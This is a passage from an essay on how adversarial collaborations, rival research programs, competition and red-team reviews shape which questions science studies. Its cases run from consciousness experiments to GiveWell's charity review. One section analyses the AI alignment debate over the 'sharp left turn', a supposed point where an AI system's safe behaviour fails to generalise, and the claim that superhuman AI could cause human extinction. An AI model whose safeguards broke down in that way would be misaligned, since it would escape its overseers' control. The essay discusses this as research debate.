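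Kahneman expected people to find this sort of explanation once they know a result. Dehaene had agreed beforehand that the second burst should occur, and the registered prediction makes it easy to see that he has changed his account. He could still be right, because a separate memory test suggested that people were conscious of the pictures, but it didn't suggest that they stayed conscious of each one the whole time it was shown.

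*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) argues that a better experiment would not have avoided this outcome, because the theories disagree about what consciousness is, not just what it does. This argument has some merit, since each camp can give up a claim about a brain region and keep its central idea. But the missing second burst is still a problem for workspace theory as its proponents had described it. They now need either a different account of how an experience ends or evidence that participants had stopped paying attention.

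The consortium presented its findings in New York in June 2023. That September, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that the experiments had little bearing on the theory's core ideas. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls 2023 a particularly low point in a sometimes acrimonious debate.

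People can reject the label "pseudoscience" and still accept the point about the experiments. *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (2026), by researchers who see value in a more modest version of it, notes that the study tested only some of the theory's intuitions and used no stand-in for phi. Dehaene made the same point about phi in his commentary.

*Nature* put the paper through several rounds of review, and the reviews are public. During review, the consortium found and listed further discrepancies between its registered plan and its work. Most were small. For example, parts of the plan gave two directions for the pictures, but the experiment had three.

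### Questions the study left out

The study covers a lot as a test of whether these two camps are right about certain brain areas, but much less as a search for the best theory of consciousness. According to PsyPost, a 2022 review listed 22 theories based in the biology of the brain, and a 2024 count with a looser scope found more than 200.

Ferrante and colleagues chose their two theories because a systematic review had found both prominent in the field. The choice of experiment also affected which theories stayed in. Three of the neutral researchers, Oscar Ferrante, Rony Hirschhorn and Alex Lepauvre, described the project on Paul Middlebrooks's podcast *Brain Inspired* (2025). Hirschhorn said that more theories had taken part at first, and that theorists could opt out if they didn't think the experiments could test their view. That is fair to the theorists, but it means a question could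 be dropped because it didn't suit the task.

The biggest omission from the task was a comparison between pictures people saw and pictures they missed. Without one, nobody can tell which recorded activity belongs to conscious seeing and which would have happened anyway. The experiment also tested only vision, and only with still pictures on a screen. It could not show whether any brain area is necessary for consciousness, because the researchers recorded activity without interfering with it.

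The collaborators knew about several of these gaps and had planned a second experiment, a video game, from early on. *COGITATE* (2025), an account by the project's funder, Templeton World Charity Foundation, describes a game in which players collect falling objects while faces and other images appear in the background. The researchers can compare the images people notice with the ones they miss.

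Ferrante and colleagues defend the narrowness of the first experiment on the grounds that they were trying to find errors in the theories, not to discover which brain activity produces consciousness. Clear pictures suit that purpose, because nobody can blame a failed prediction on a faint signal. This is a good reason to take the failed predictions seriously, but it doesn't strengthen the confirmed ones. The consortium itself says that those also fit other theories and so cannot serve as evidence for either of these two in particular.

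Other theories share some of the failed predictions. Some "higher-order" theories, which say that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state to itself, also hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies what we consciously see. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the study's lesson about what researchers measure is more important than its lesson about the two theories.

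### Questions the study brought to light

The collaboration exposed one gap before anyone had analysed the main data. When it began in 2018, neither camp had said precisely which brain areas its theory was about. Terms like "posterior hot zone" were so vague that researchers could interpret almost any finding in their favour. The consortium drew up a list from past studies in 2021, found it too coarse, and asked the two camps for better lists. It approved the final version in June 2022. Liad Mudrik, one of the project's leaders, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that forcing the camps to specify their theories' predictions was progress in itself.

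If the prefrontal cortex holds information about whether something is a face but not about which way the face points, it may broadcast only abstract categories, and workspace theorists would have to redefine its role. IIT theorists have to explain how people go on seeing a face's direction after the information about it has faded from the recordings.

In his commentary, Dehaene asks how long a person stays conscious of a picture that is still in view. Both camps had approved a design that took the answer for granted. The question came up only after the second burst failed to appear, much as the fillers in the Linda experiments became an issue only after the results were in. Dehaene suggests measuring how long awareness lasts by having participants report their experience. He also doubts that they were ever aware of which way the pictures faced, since it never mattered to their task. If he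 is right, we can conclude little from the failure to find this information in the prefrontal cortex.

The consortium also found that it had no agreed way to combine results from different methods and predictions of unequal importance, so it called for a formal framework. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026) presents the second version of an attempt at one, an index for comparing consciousness theories.

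The consortium has released its data, so outsiders can search it for other gaps. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) describes one part of the data. Outsiders can use these recordings to study new questions, but not questions that need a different task.

### Other theories and the cost of testing them

The foundation is paying for five adversarial collaborations on consciousness, and Cogitate was the first. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Animal studies let researchers interfere with brain activity, which addresses one of the gaps in the human study.

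Another collaboration, INTREPID, compares IIT with two theories that explain experience through the brain's predictions about the world. One of its experiments concerns the blind spot, a patch of the visual field where the eye detects no light. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a test of IIT's claim that differences in the brain's connections should distort people's sense of space there, even without neural activity.

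INTREPID's researchers designed this experiment mainly to test IIT, and the project's other experiments to test its rivals. Each experiment can therefore address a question that matters greatly to one theory and little to the others. But proponents of the other theories may need extra assumptions to make any prediction, and may have little confidence in it, according to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*. All three of these collaborations include IIT, so they widen the range of questions more than the range of theories.

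Cogitate took seven years, from a planning meeting in Seattle in March 2018 to publication in April 2025. The paper has 41 authors, and eleven institutions took part. Hirschhorn was in the second year of her bachelor's degree when the project started and was doing a doctorate when the paper appeared. The pandemic caused some of the delay and left the consortium with 34 epilepsy patients instead of the 50 it had hoped for. Lepauvre told Middlebrooks that the researchers also spent a lot of time on details nobody had specified, such as how to analyse the data and which brain regions counted. Each time, the neutral researchers had to go back to the theorists.

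The 22 theories in the 2022 review could form 231 pairs. Nobody would need to test them all, since some theories share predictions and one project can compare three theories at once. But at this price funders can afford only a few such tests, and they have to decide which disputes are worth testing before they know the results.

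## Competing teams and rival research programs

Competing teams don't need an arbiter or an agreed design, because each tries to reach an important result first or to show that its own theory is better. Most sciences already have some such rivalry, so it costs far less than a project like Cogitate.

Philosophers have given two independent reasons to expect rivalry to improve coverage. People who hold a different theory may ask questions that supporters of the established theory have no reason to ask. Scientists who compete for credit may also divide themselves among several approaches, because each can have a better chance of earning credit on an approach with fewer people.

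### Questions that a rival theory raises

Imre Lakatos, whose view of failed predictions the Cogitate researchers followed, set out his account of science in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He called the core assumptions of a research program its "hard core". When a prediction fails, the program's members keep the hard core and change the "protective belt" of secondary assumptions around it. Each program also has a "positive heuristic", a rough plan of which problems to tackle next and which difficulties to ignore for now, so anyone who joins a program also takes on a research agenda.

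In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers again assumed an unseen planet and searched for one they called Vulcan, which does not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity, his new theory of gravity.

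Lakatos called a program "progressive" while its members' adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and "degenerating" when they only explain away results afterward. But astronomers in 1860 could not have known which kind of program theirs was. They had a correct measurement of Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years, and most took it as a reason to ask what else was near the Sun, while few asked whether the law of gravity was wrong. Careful people can miss a question because their program treats the answer as settled. Members of another program, with a different hard core of assumptions, may find the question obvious.

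Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, made the stronger claim that scientists can discover some of the facts that refute a theory only with the help of an alternative. His main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid.

The second law of thermodynamics, in its strict nineteenth-century form, implies that nothing can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work. A jiggling grain in water does this on a tiny scale, because the water's heat keeps it moving. To show this directly, one would have to measure the grain's motion and the work it does against the water's resistance, and then show that the water had lost exactly that much heat. Feyerabend argues in *Against Method* that the laws of nature rule out such precise measurements, because any instrument would have random fluctuations of its own.

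The refutation came instead through the kinetic theory, according to which heat is the motion of molecules and the second law holds only on average. Einstein used this theory in 1905 to calculate how far a grain should drift. The typical distance grows with the square root of the time, so after four minutes a grain should be about twice as far from its starting point as after one. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure the grains' speed and got inconsistent results, since a grain changes direction far more often than anyone can see. Einstein's calculation showed experimenters that they should measure distance instead. Theodor Svedberg and Jean Perrin did the experiments, and Perrin's results agreed with Einstein's formula. Feyerabend points out that a rule against theories that contradict established ones would have excluded the kinetic theory, which made these experiments possible.

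Ronald Laymon objected in 1977 that Feyerabend had misread the case. He agreed that observers could not simply read the correct description of Brownian motion off their data, and that justifying one was the main scientific difficulty. But he concluded from the history that justifying a description that directly refutes thermodynamics did not require an alternative theory, and that scientists at the time had not thought it did. He allowed only that an alternative's success gives the description extra support. *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988) defends Feyerabend, arguing that nobody had refuted the second law before experiments confirmed the kinetic theory's predictions, and that nobody could have done so until some rival theory had made remarkable predictions that came true.

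This dispute is about what it takes to justify a refutation. Coverage requires only the weaker claim that a rival theory makes people more likely to ask the question. The history gives that claim some support. The botanist Robert Brown described Brownian motion in 1828, and for decades hardly anyone connected it with the laws of heat. The physicist Louis-Georges Gouy pointed out the conflict in 1888, and Henri Poincaré did so again in 1904. Both men wrote before Einstein's calculation, which supports Laymon. However, the kinetic theory was already well known by then, so it may well have helped them see the conflict.

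One episode cannot show how often this happens, but philosophers had largely accepted the general idea by 1988, when *On the Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis* called it the received view that scientists test theories in competition with one another. A rival also has to be fairly well developed to be much use. For half a century, the kinetic theory gave people a reason to be interested in Brownian motion, but experimenters could do little about it until Einstein worked out what they should measure.

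### How competition spreads researchers

A rival theory can help only if somebody works on it, and it isn't obvious why anybody would choose the less promising one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that chemists in 1787 rate the old phlogiston theory of burning at 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry at 0.49. An experiment at noon reverses the figures, and every rational chemist changes sides. Each has followed the evidence, but the result is bad for the community because nobody is left to check whether the abandoned theory could recover. Kitcher thinks it was good for geology that a few people, notably Alexander du Toit, kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that nothing could move continents.

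Kitcher suggests that less noble motives might solve the problem. In his example, researchers race to find the structure of an important molecule, using either X-ray crystallography or guesswork with models. Suppose the first person to find the structure wins a prize, and everybody using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If *n* people use a method that has a chance *p*(*n*) of succeeding, each of them has a chance *p*(*n*)/*n* of winning. A researcher should switch methods if doing so would raise their chance of winning.

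In a simple example, six researchers can work on two methods, A and B, at most one of which is right. With *n* people on it, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Each extra person adds half as much to a method's chance of success as the one before. However many people join, A's chance stays below 0.6 and B's below 0.3.

| Researchers on A and B | Chance that somebody succeeds | Each A researcher's chance of the prize | Each B researcher's chance of the prize |
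|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0.59 | 0.098 | none there |
| 5 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.79 | 0.175 | 0.088 |

If all six want only to use the better method, they all choose A, and the chance that somebody finds the structure is 0.59. Once they compete for the prize, one of them moves to B, where a lone researcher has a 0.150 chance of winning, compared with 0.098 for staying on A with the other five. The chance that somebody finds the structure then rises to 0.73. A second person would have a 0.113 chance of winning by moving and has 0.116 by staying, so nobody else moves. If two people were already on B, one of them would go back to A for the same reason.

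The best arrangements are 4 people on A and 2 on B, or 3 on each, which both give 0.79. They tie because the fourth person on A and the third person on B would each add 0.0375. Competition captures most of the benefit of dividing the work, but it leaves too many people on A, the favourite. Kitcher's shortcut of dividing people in proportion to the methods' highest possible chances would give 4 and 2 here. It works only if the smaller group is large enough to come close to its method's limit, and two people are too few for B.

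Suppose there is a third question, such as whether the molecule is poisonous, and nobody offers a prize for answering it. A researcher who works on it expects to win nothing, so working on A is a better choice however crowded A is. Adding sixty competitors would not change this, because it would lower everybody's chances on A and B but never to zero. If the answer to the third question decides whether anyone can use the molecule, competition has worked well on the question with a prize but left the decisive one unstudied.

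People work on unrewarded questions out of curiosity or conviction, and Kitcher mentions perseverance, personal loyalty and devotion to political causes as other motives that might help spread researchers out. But these motives come from outside the competition, and so does the prize, since somebody has to decide in advance which questions deserve one.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains why the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and others get little, however close they came. He treats this "priority rule" as a way of allocating people to research programs so that society benefits as much as possible. Once somebody has found the structure of a molecule, finding it again adds little, so rewarding the second discovery would attract people to work that society hardly needs. Strevens argues that the priority rule suits exactly those cases where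 later successes bring little additional benefit.

A second discovery may be worth more than this suggests if the first one was wrong. Romero (2017) objects that Kitcher and Strevens tacitly assume that findings will replicate, when many do not. Romero also argues that the priority rule systematically discourages people from checking. If so, competition could widen the range of approaches while weakening verification.

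Some new approaches also need a critical mass of people before they make progress. In a second version of his model, Kitcher lets the chance of success rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again. In that case, nobody may gain by leaving the popular method first, so a large community can get stuck with everyone using it. His remedy is "a certain amount of local autocracy", meaning laboratory directors who can move a whole team at once. A question that nobody has begun to study is likely to face this difficulty, even if there is a prize for answering it.

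Kitcher applies similar reasoning to theories. Suppose one theory has a 0.55 chance of being true and its rival has a 0.45 chance. If everybody works on the first, the community gains 10 units of value if it is true and loses 10 if it is false, so the expected value is 1. If the community divides its work, suppose the true theory has an even chance of overcoming its current problems. That outcome is worth only 6 because the work on the false theory is partly wasted, but the expected value rises to 3. Dividing the work would be a mistake only if the evidence strongly favoured one theory, if even a true theory had little chance of proving itself, or if acting at once was much more valuable than waiting.

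Kitcher and Strevens both assume that researchers know a lot about their chances. If all six researchers in the example wrongly believed that B could never do better than 0.15, the first to switch would expect 0.075, and nobody would leave A. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested such assumptions by simulation in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*. They found that the models' conclusions no longer hold when the assumptions are weakened, and that some conditions produce the opposite outcome.

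*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) replaces the race to a single goal with a model in which simulated scientists explore a map of approaches to a topic. Each location is one approach, including its research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The height of a location is the scientific significance of what a researcher would learn there. The scientists start at random in low-lying areas and know only the places that they or others have visited. "Controls" climb without regard to anyone else, "followers" are drawn to approaches that others have already taken, and "mavericks" avoid those approaches.

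A population of followers did worse than a population of controls. Mavericks did far better than either, and a few of them also made followers more productive, so Weisberg and Muldoon think a mixture is ideal in many fields. Their model comes closer to testing coverage than Kitcher's does, since the simulated scientists can differ in the questions they ask as well as the methods they use. However, the model covers only one topic, and everyone in it agrees about which results are significant. Mavericks can explore that topic more thoroughly, but they can never find out that another topic matters more. The simulation's rules also make them avoid the crowd, so it doesn't explain why a scientist with a career to think about would do so.

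### What racing does to the choice and quality of projects

Economists have been less optimistic about competition. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) model two teams that each choose a project from a range. The more similar their projects are, the more likely the teams are to succeed or fail together. More unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winner takes the whole reward. Under these assumptions, the teams choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society.

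Their reason is easiest to see with a simplified case. Two teams use the same approach, which has a 50% chance of working. If it works, both succeed, and each is equally likely to be first, so each has a 25% chance of the prize. One team considers an unusual approach that has only a 30% chance of working, independently of the other. If it switches, it wins alone when the other team fails and wins half the time when both succeed:

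0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.225.

The team is better off staying where it is, even though switching would raise the chance that at least one team succeeds from 50% to 65%. The rival would gain most, as its chance of the prize would rise from 25% to 42.5%. Dasgupta and Maskin trace the problem to this effect. A team that moves away from its rival makes the rival more likely to succeed when the team itself fails, and the team has no reason to count that as a benefit.

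This is consistent with Kitcher, who finds that competitors do better than researchers who all choose the best method. Dasgupta and Maskin find that competitors choose projects that are more similar than an ideal planner would choose. In the example of the six researchers, competition moved one of them to B, which is better than none, but a planner would have moved two or three. Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative, and their model has only two teams, but they end by complaining that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!"

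Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have studied actual races in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field is well suited to studying competition because scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) begins with a model in which scientists decide whether to take on a project and how long to spend on it. More time improves the work but increases the risk that somebody else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them and do them worst.

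To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how promising each structure would have looked before anyone solved it, and compared this with the amount of competition, the time the scientists took and the quality of the result. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality. Because important proteins may simply be harder to study, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to worry about publishing first, and found a weaker pattern. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

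Losing such a race harms a team, but less than it does in the simple models. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) used the archive to identify teams that had worked on the same structure at about the same time. Those that came second were 2.6% less likely to publish and received less attention, but the contests were not winner-take-all. Sharing the rewards is fairer to the losers and encourages some replication. It also weakens the incentive for Kitcher's researchers to leave a crowded method, because a runner-up still gets something.

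These studies show that scientists in one field crowd into the most promising projects and rush to finish them. They can't show how many valuable projects the crowding left untouched, because the archive contains only the structures that somebody solved. Structural biology is also unusual because everybody knows what a successful answer looks like. In fields where they don't, racing may be harder, and researchers may be freer to choose different questions.

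### The race for the human genome

Two rival teams shared a clear goal, to sequence the human genome (the complete set of human DNA), but disagreed about method. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a new company, soon called Celera, that planned to sequence the genome in three years.

The public teams divided the DNA into large segments, mapped each one to its place on the chromosomes, and then broke it into fragments short enough for their machines to read. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and relied on computers to put the fragments in order. Two scientists had proposed this method for the human genome in 1997, and the public project had decided against it. Human DNA is so repetitive that critics thought a computer would often be unable to tell where a fragment belonged. The public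 project had therefore knowingly left open the question of whether the method would work, and a competitor had a reason to take it up. Celera first used the method on the fruit fly, in partnership with publicly funded researchers, and published that genome in March 2000.

Competition also changed the public project's timetable. Within months of Venter's announcement, the project's leaders moved the completion date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft before then. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. Sequencing machines also improved in those years, so Celera's challenge may not explain all of the speedup.

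The race did not clearly answer the question about method. Celera had combined its own data with data that the public project had released. In 2002, leaders of the public project argued that Celera's result therefore did not show that its method could work alone, and Celera's scientists disputed this. The two sides had not agreed beforehand on what would count as a fair test, a step that adversarial collaboration requires.

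Both the public and private human genome projects left out much of the most repetitive DNA, including the regions around the centromeres, the narrow parts of chromosomes that help divide them between new cells. When the public project declared the genome complete in 2003, about 8% was still missing. Researchers knew this, but the machines of the time couldn't read long enough stretches to put these regions in order, and there was little prestige in trying once both sides had announced success. In 2022 a different group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, published a sequence that filled nearly all the gaps, using machines that read much longer pieces.

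A third competitor with the same machines would probably have left out the same 8%, since rivalry could do little about a shared technical limit. Both sides also read DNA from only a few people, and most of the public sequence came from one donor. This was reasonable for a first reference copy but much less useful for learning how genomes vary between populations. That question needed a different project, and the race gave neither side an incentive to start one.

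### Rival programs in AI alignment

Critics have accused the main AI alignment agendas of missing the central problem. In July 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that had worked on alignment for longer than most, published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The essay reviewed a range of research proposals and explained why he thought most of them neglected what mattered.

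The "hard bit" Soares has in mind is the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will generalise very widely, making it good at tasks far from those in its training. He thinks its good behaviour will not generalise so well, and that many of the properties that made it safe before will break down. MIRI's usual analogy is with evolution. Humans evolved a sex drive that reliably led to children, but as their abilities grew they invented contraception, which let them satisfy the drive without having children.

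Soares objects to what the research leaves out. He could accept every published result on training today's models to be honest or harmless and still say that the research does not address the moment when such training stops working. In another essay from the same period, he wrote that almost nobody was focusing on the technical problems that seemed most central to him.

One of the targets was Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center and was looking for ways to make an AI system reveal what it knows even when its training does not reward this. In replies to Soares and his colleagues, Christiano said he spent much of his time looking for the best arguments that his own plans would fail. He found their arguments for why alignment is hard too vague to be worth engaging with, and accepted that they might say the same about his hopes for solving it. Quintin Pope, another alignment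 researcher, criticised the analogy in 2023. He argued that evolution shaped how people learn but did not directly control what they learned in their lifetimes, whereas developers train an AI model directly on the behaviour they want.

Pope's reply is a good reason not to rely heavily on the analogy, but the conclusion could be true without it. Christiano's reply matters more for judging this as a contest between research programs. Brownian motion became a test of thermodynamics when Einstein could tell experimenters what to measure. Soares has a view about what established research leaves out, but he hasn't offered a comparable prediction about systems researchers can study now. He might answer that the breakdown would occur only in systems more capable than those available. That may be so, and it would make the gap more dangerous, but it also makes it very hard for other researchers to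 put his question on their agenda.

The rivalry has since become more one-sided. In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, partly because it doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. In September 2025 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction and calls on governments to stop its development. Readers disagreed about whether "current techniques" meant only today's training methods or also included safety plans that companies have not yet carried out. If the phrase includes those plans, Soares and Yudkowsky need to show that each one would fail. If it covers only today's methods, the title may be literally false even if the danger is real.

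AI agents working on problems with a single measure of success, as in Anthropic's experiment, are unlikely to take up Soares's question. Nobody has such a measure for the sharp left turn, so agents working to raise a score have no more reason to study it than the six researchers had to study the poison. Bowkis and colleagues question how well people can judge the breadth of such research. Their doubts overlap with Soares's complaint but don't depend on his theory of how AI systems will change.

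As of 2026, neither side has persuaded the other, and new evidence alone is unlikely to change that. If new models continue to behave well, Soares can say that the turn has not come yet, and if they behave badly, the companies can say that they have another fault to fix. Lakatos would recognise both moves, and neither is dishonest. In an adversarial collaboration, Soares would say which abilities he expects a model to have before its training begins to fail, and the companies would say which failures they could not attribute to an ordinary fault. Both sides would record their answers before anyone built the model.

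## Red-team reviews of a research agenda

Soares criticised the alignment companies' research without being asked, and nobody had to answer him. In a red-team review, an organisation asks for criticism, chooses the critics, shows them its work and, if it wants the review to have any effect, promises to respond.

### How a review works

The organisation first chooses the team. The people who did the research know it best, but they share its assumptions and may not want to find fault with it. Colleagues from another department have less to defend but need time to learn the subject. Outside experts may know things that nobody inside does, although they may not know which decisions depend on the research.

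The organisation also decides what the team may read, which matters more for an agenda than for a paper. Reviewers of a paper usually take its question as given and check whether the methods suit it and the conclusions follow. To review an agenda, they have to judge what is missing, and finished research is a poor guide to that. If the invented AI laboratory gave a red team only its five test reports, the team might find a coding error or a badly worded test. If it also handed over the planning document, the team might notice the question about long jobs in eleventh place. A list of the work customers wanted done could lead the team to that question even if nobody at the laboratory had thought of it.

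Reviewers need to see what an organisation decided not to do, but many organisations keep poor records of this. GiveWell publishes short notes on programs it has stopped investigating after a first look, so that outsiders can see its reasons and respond.

Reviewers also need to be asked the right question. Alex, a GiveWell staff member, wrote rough notes on this with help from the AI model Claude, using grants to screen pregnant women for syphilis as the example. Alex would ask a red team for the top ways GiveWell could be wrong about these programs and what research the team would do first over the next year. The team would then rank the issues most likely to change the grants.

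Alex wants reviewers to concentrate on large issues. They might start from the aim of preventing syphilis in newborns, ignore the existing program, and see whether they arrive at the same plan. They might also ask why other big funders don't support this work. These questions are about what the program might leave out. A separate list covers numbers to check, such as the accuracy of the test and the share of women who complete their treatment. A journal referee would spend most of their time on that list.

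Finally, the organisation has to make sure the red team's points are answered. A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors have dealt with the referees' objections. A research agenda has no editor, so the organisation must decide who will reply to each point, who will do the extra research, and when someone will check that both were done.

### GiveWell's review of its top charities

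GiveWell published unusually full accounts of its review and what followed. By 2023 donors had given more than a billion dollars to its four top charities on its recommendation. The charities provide drugs to prevent malaria during the rainy season, insecticide-treated bed nets, vitamin A supplements, and small payments to parents who have their infants vaccinated. GiveWell estimates that tens of thousands of hours of research went into the recommendations, but many people had done this work over many years, and it wanted to examine the work as a whole.

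Between August and November 2023, about five researchers spent two weeks full time on each charity. Most had little experience with the subject, which GiveWell saw as an advantage because they would have fewer prejudices. Another five to seven researchers who knew the subject answered their questions and assessed their arguments. The team had to say which issues mattered most, how GiveWell might be over- or underestimating each charity's impact, and whether it would choose the same approach if it were looking at the program for the first time.

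Nine outside experts also took part, between one and four for each charity. GiveWell asked them whether they understood its case for the program and which of its claims seemed wrong. Most wrote reviews, which GiveWell published, and some met the team. GiveWell disclosed that one reviewer's employer had received GiveWell grants and that another reviewer had once advised Helen Keller Intl, the charity whose vitamin A program he was reviewing.

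The result was a list of 14 issues, which GiveWell described as a to-do list rather than final verdicts. It classed four as mistakes and the other ten as known issues that it had given low priority. The table shows the scores out of ten that GiveWell gave its progress in December 2025.

| Issue | GiveWell's classification | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| People who would have got nets, vaccines or supplements anyway | Mistake | 7 |
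| Reliance on a single source for death rates | Mistake | 8 |
| Overlap between health programs in the same place | Mistake | 7 |
| Too little contact with outside experts | Mistake | 8 |
| Other ways to get people to use effective treatments | Low priority | 5 |
| Effect of its grants on what other funders do | Low priority | 5 |
| Whether nets, drugs and vaccines still work as well as assumed | Low priority | 7 |
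| Inconsistent assumptions about different programs | Low priority | 8 |
| Overcomplicated models | Low priority | 5 |
| Effects that the models may miss | Low priority | 4 |
| What happens when payments for vaccination stop | Low priority | 7 |
| Odd data on costs and monitoring | Low priority | 7 |
| Too few checks against outside data | Low priority | 7 |
| Doubt about how many lives vitamin A saves | Low priority | 7 |

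GiveWell staff already knew about most of the gaps the red team reported. In November 2020, they first raised the possibility that the measles vaccine was working poorly in Nigeria. Three years later, GiveWell had done some reading on it but had not paid for any new research. It had commissioned research on how long newer types of mosquito net last, but had not yet included the evidence in its estimates.

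An organisation in this position might learn a lot from rereading its own list of postponed work, which would take far less effort than a red team. But the review's method may partly explain why most of the gaps it found, ten of them, were already known. The reviewers were new to the subject and relied on experienced colleagues to answer their questions, so they were likely to hear about problems those colleagues had already noticed. Gaps that nobody at GiveWell knew about would have been harder for this team to find, so they could be more common than the review's findings suggest.

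The two groups are not entirely separate. GiveWell already knew of the question of what happens when payments for vaccination stop, but it now says that not pursuing it was a mistake. GiveWell's 2022 prize contest had also already produced one of the criticisms the team took up, about how vaccinating one child protects others.

### The forecast and the later check

In September 2024 GiveWell published a forecast of what the review would change. It expected to make between $5 million and $40 million of grants that year that it would not have made otherwise, and to drop an amount in the same range that it would have made, out of about $325 million. In December 2025 it estimated that the review had added about $37 million and prevented about $20 million, out of about $340 million.

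Both results fall within the forecast ranges, but this was an easy test. The top of each range was eight times the bottom, and most of 2024 had passed by the time GiveWell published the forecast. GiveWell had also already changed some grants in response to the review.

The later figures are also GiveWell's own estimates, and they depend on judging what it would have done without the review. Staff gave the review a percentage of the credit for each decision. If they turned down a $10 million grant and gave the review 70% of the credit, they counted $7 million. GiveWell acknowledges that some of the changes might have happened anyway. A firmer estimate would need a list, written before the red team began, of the grants staff expected to make.

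Most of the money moved because of one of the four mistakes. GiveWell needs to know how many young children die in each Nigerian state to decide where to pay for vaccinations. It had relied on figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. The red team found that these figures were negatively correlated with United Nations estimates across the states where the program worked, so states with high death rates in one source tended to have low ones in the other. In Chad, the UN estimate of malaria deaths among children under five was about two and a half times the institute's.

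After GiveWell began to combine several sources, it gave more than $29 million to malaria programs in Chad and renewed a $5 million grant in Cameroon. It also decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra, where it had overestimated the number of deaths. It attributes about $34 million of added grants and $14 million of prevented grants to combining sources. More contact with outside experts accounts for about $4 million more in prevented grants. Everything else, including the ten issues GiveWell had known about, accounts for only two or three million dollars each of added and prevented grants.

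Most of the gaps were therefore known, but the one that mattered most in 2024 apparently was not. GiveWell says it had taken the data too much at face value, so people had stopped noticing the assumption rather than deciding to check it against a second source later. The reviewers found the problem by comparing the sources, without any new research.

The money moved in one year is an imperfect measure of the other issues, since some will take longer to affect a decision. Others changed GiveWell's estimates but not its grants. For example, it had assumed, based on trials about thirty years old, that only 5% to 10% of people would get bed nets if it didn't pay for a campaign. It now estimates that 23% to 29% of children under five would sleep under nets from other sources, depending on the country. This lowers its estimate of net campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%, but GiveWell funded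 the same ones. The old figure was a serious error, and correcting it could matter a great deal for a program that only just qualified for funding. On the strict definition, though, it was not a gap for the 2024 grants, because correcting it didn't change them.

The progress scores average 7.5 for the four mistakes and 6.2 for the ten issues with low priority. One would expect this difference, since people who postpone a question usually have a reason, which may still apply. GiveWell considered paying for surveys of vitamin A deficiency but decided it would learn too little for the $1.5 million to $4 million they cost per country. It also postponed most of its research on how its grants affect other funders, because cuts to American foreign aid were changing what those funders did.

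The comparison is weak evidence because there are only 14 scores, GiveWell awarded them to itself, and one of the low-priority issues scored as high as any mistake. The mistakes may also have been easier to fix. Who followed up could have mattered too. GiveWell gave most of this work to its malaria, nutrition and vaccines teams, which had presumably helped to set the earlier priorities. A separate team had to make sure that they dealt with the issues.

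GiveWell and Alex both point out that red teams also tend to look for bad news. An agenda can just as easily leave out a reason to do more of something, and in this case the review added more money than it removed.

GiveWell made the least progress on the broadest criticism, which is that by funding programs that each deliver a single product, it may neglect the clinics and health systems that could deliver all of them. It said in its 2024 report that it planned to publish its view on this and invite objections. By December 2025 it had begun to analyse the question internally but had not published a position.

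### A problem the review missed

When GiveWell published its report, it already knew of one problem the review had missed. GiveWell's estimate of how many deaths vitamin A prevents came from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials. After the review, outside researchers told GiveWell that the analysis showed signs of publication bias. If researchers don't publish trials with disappointing results, the average result of the published trials will be too high.

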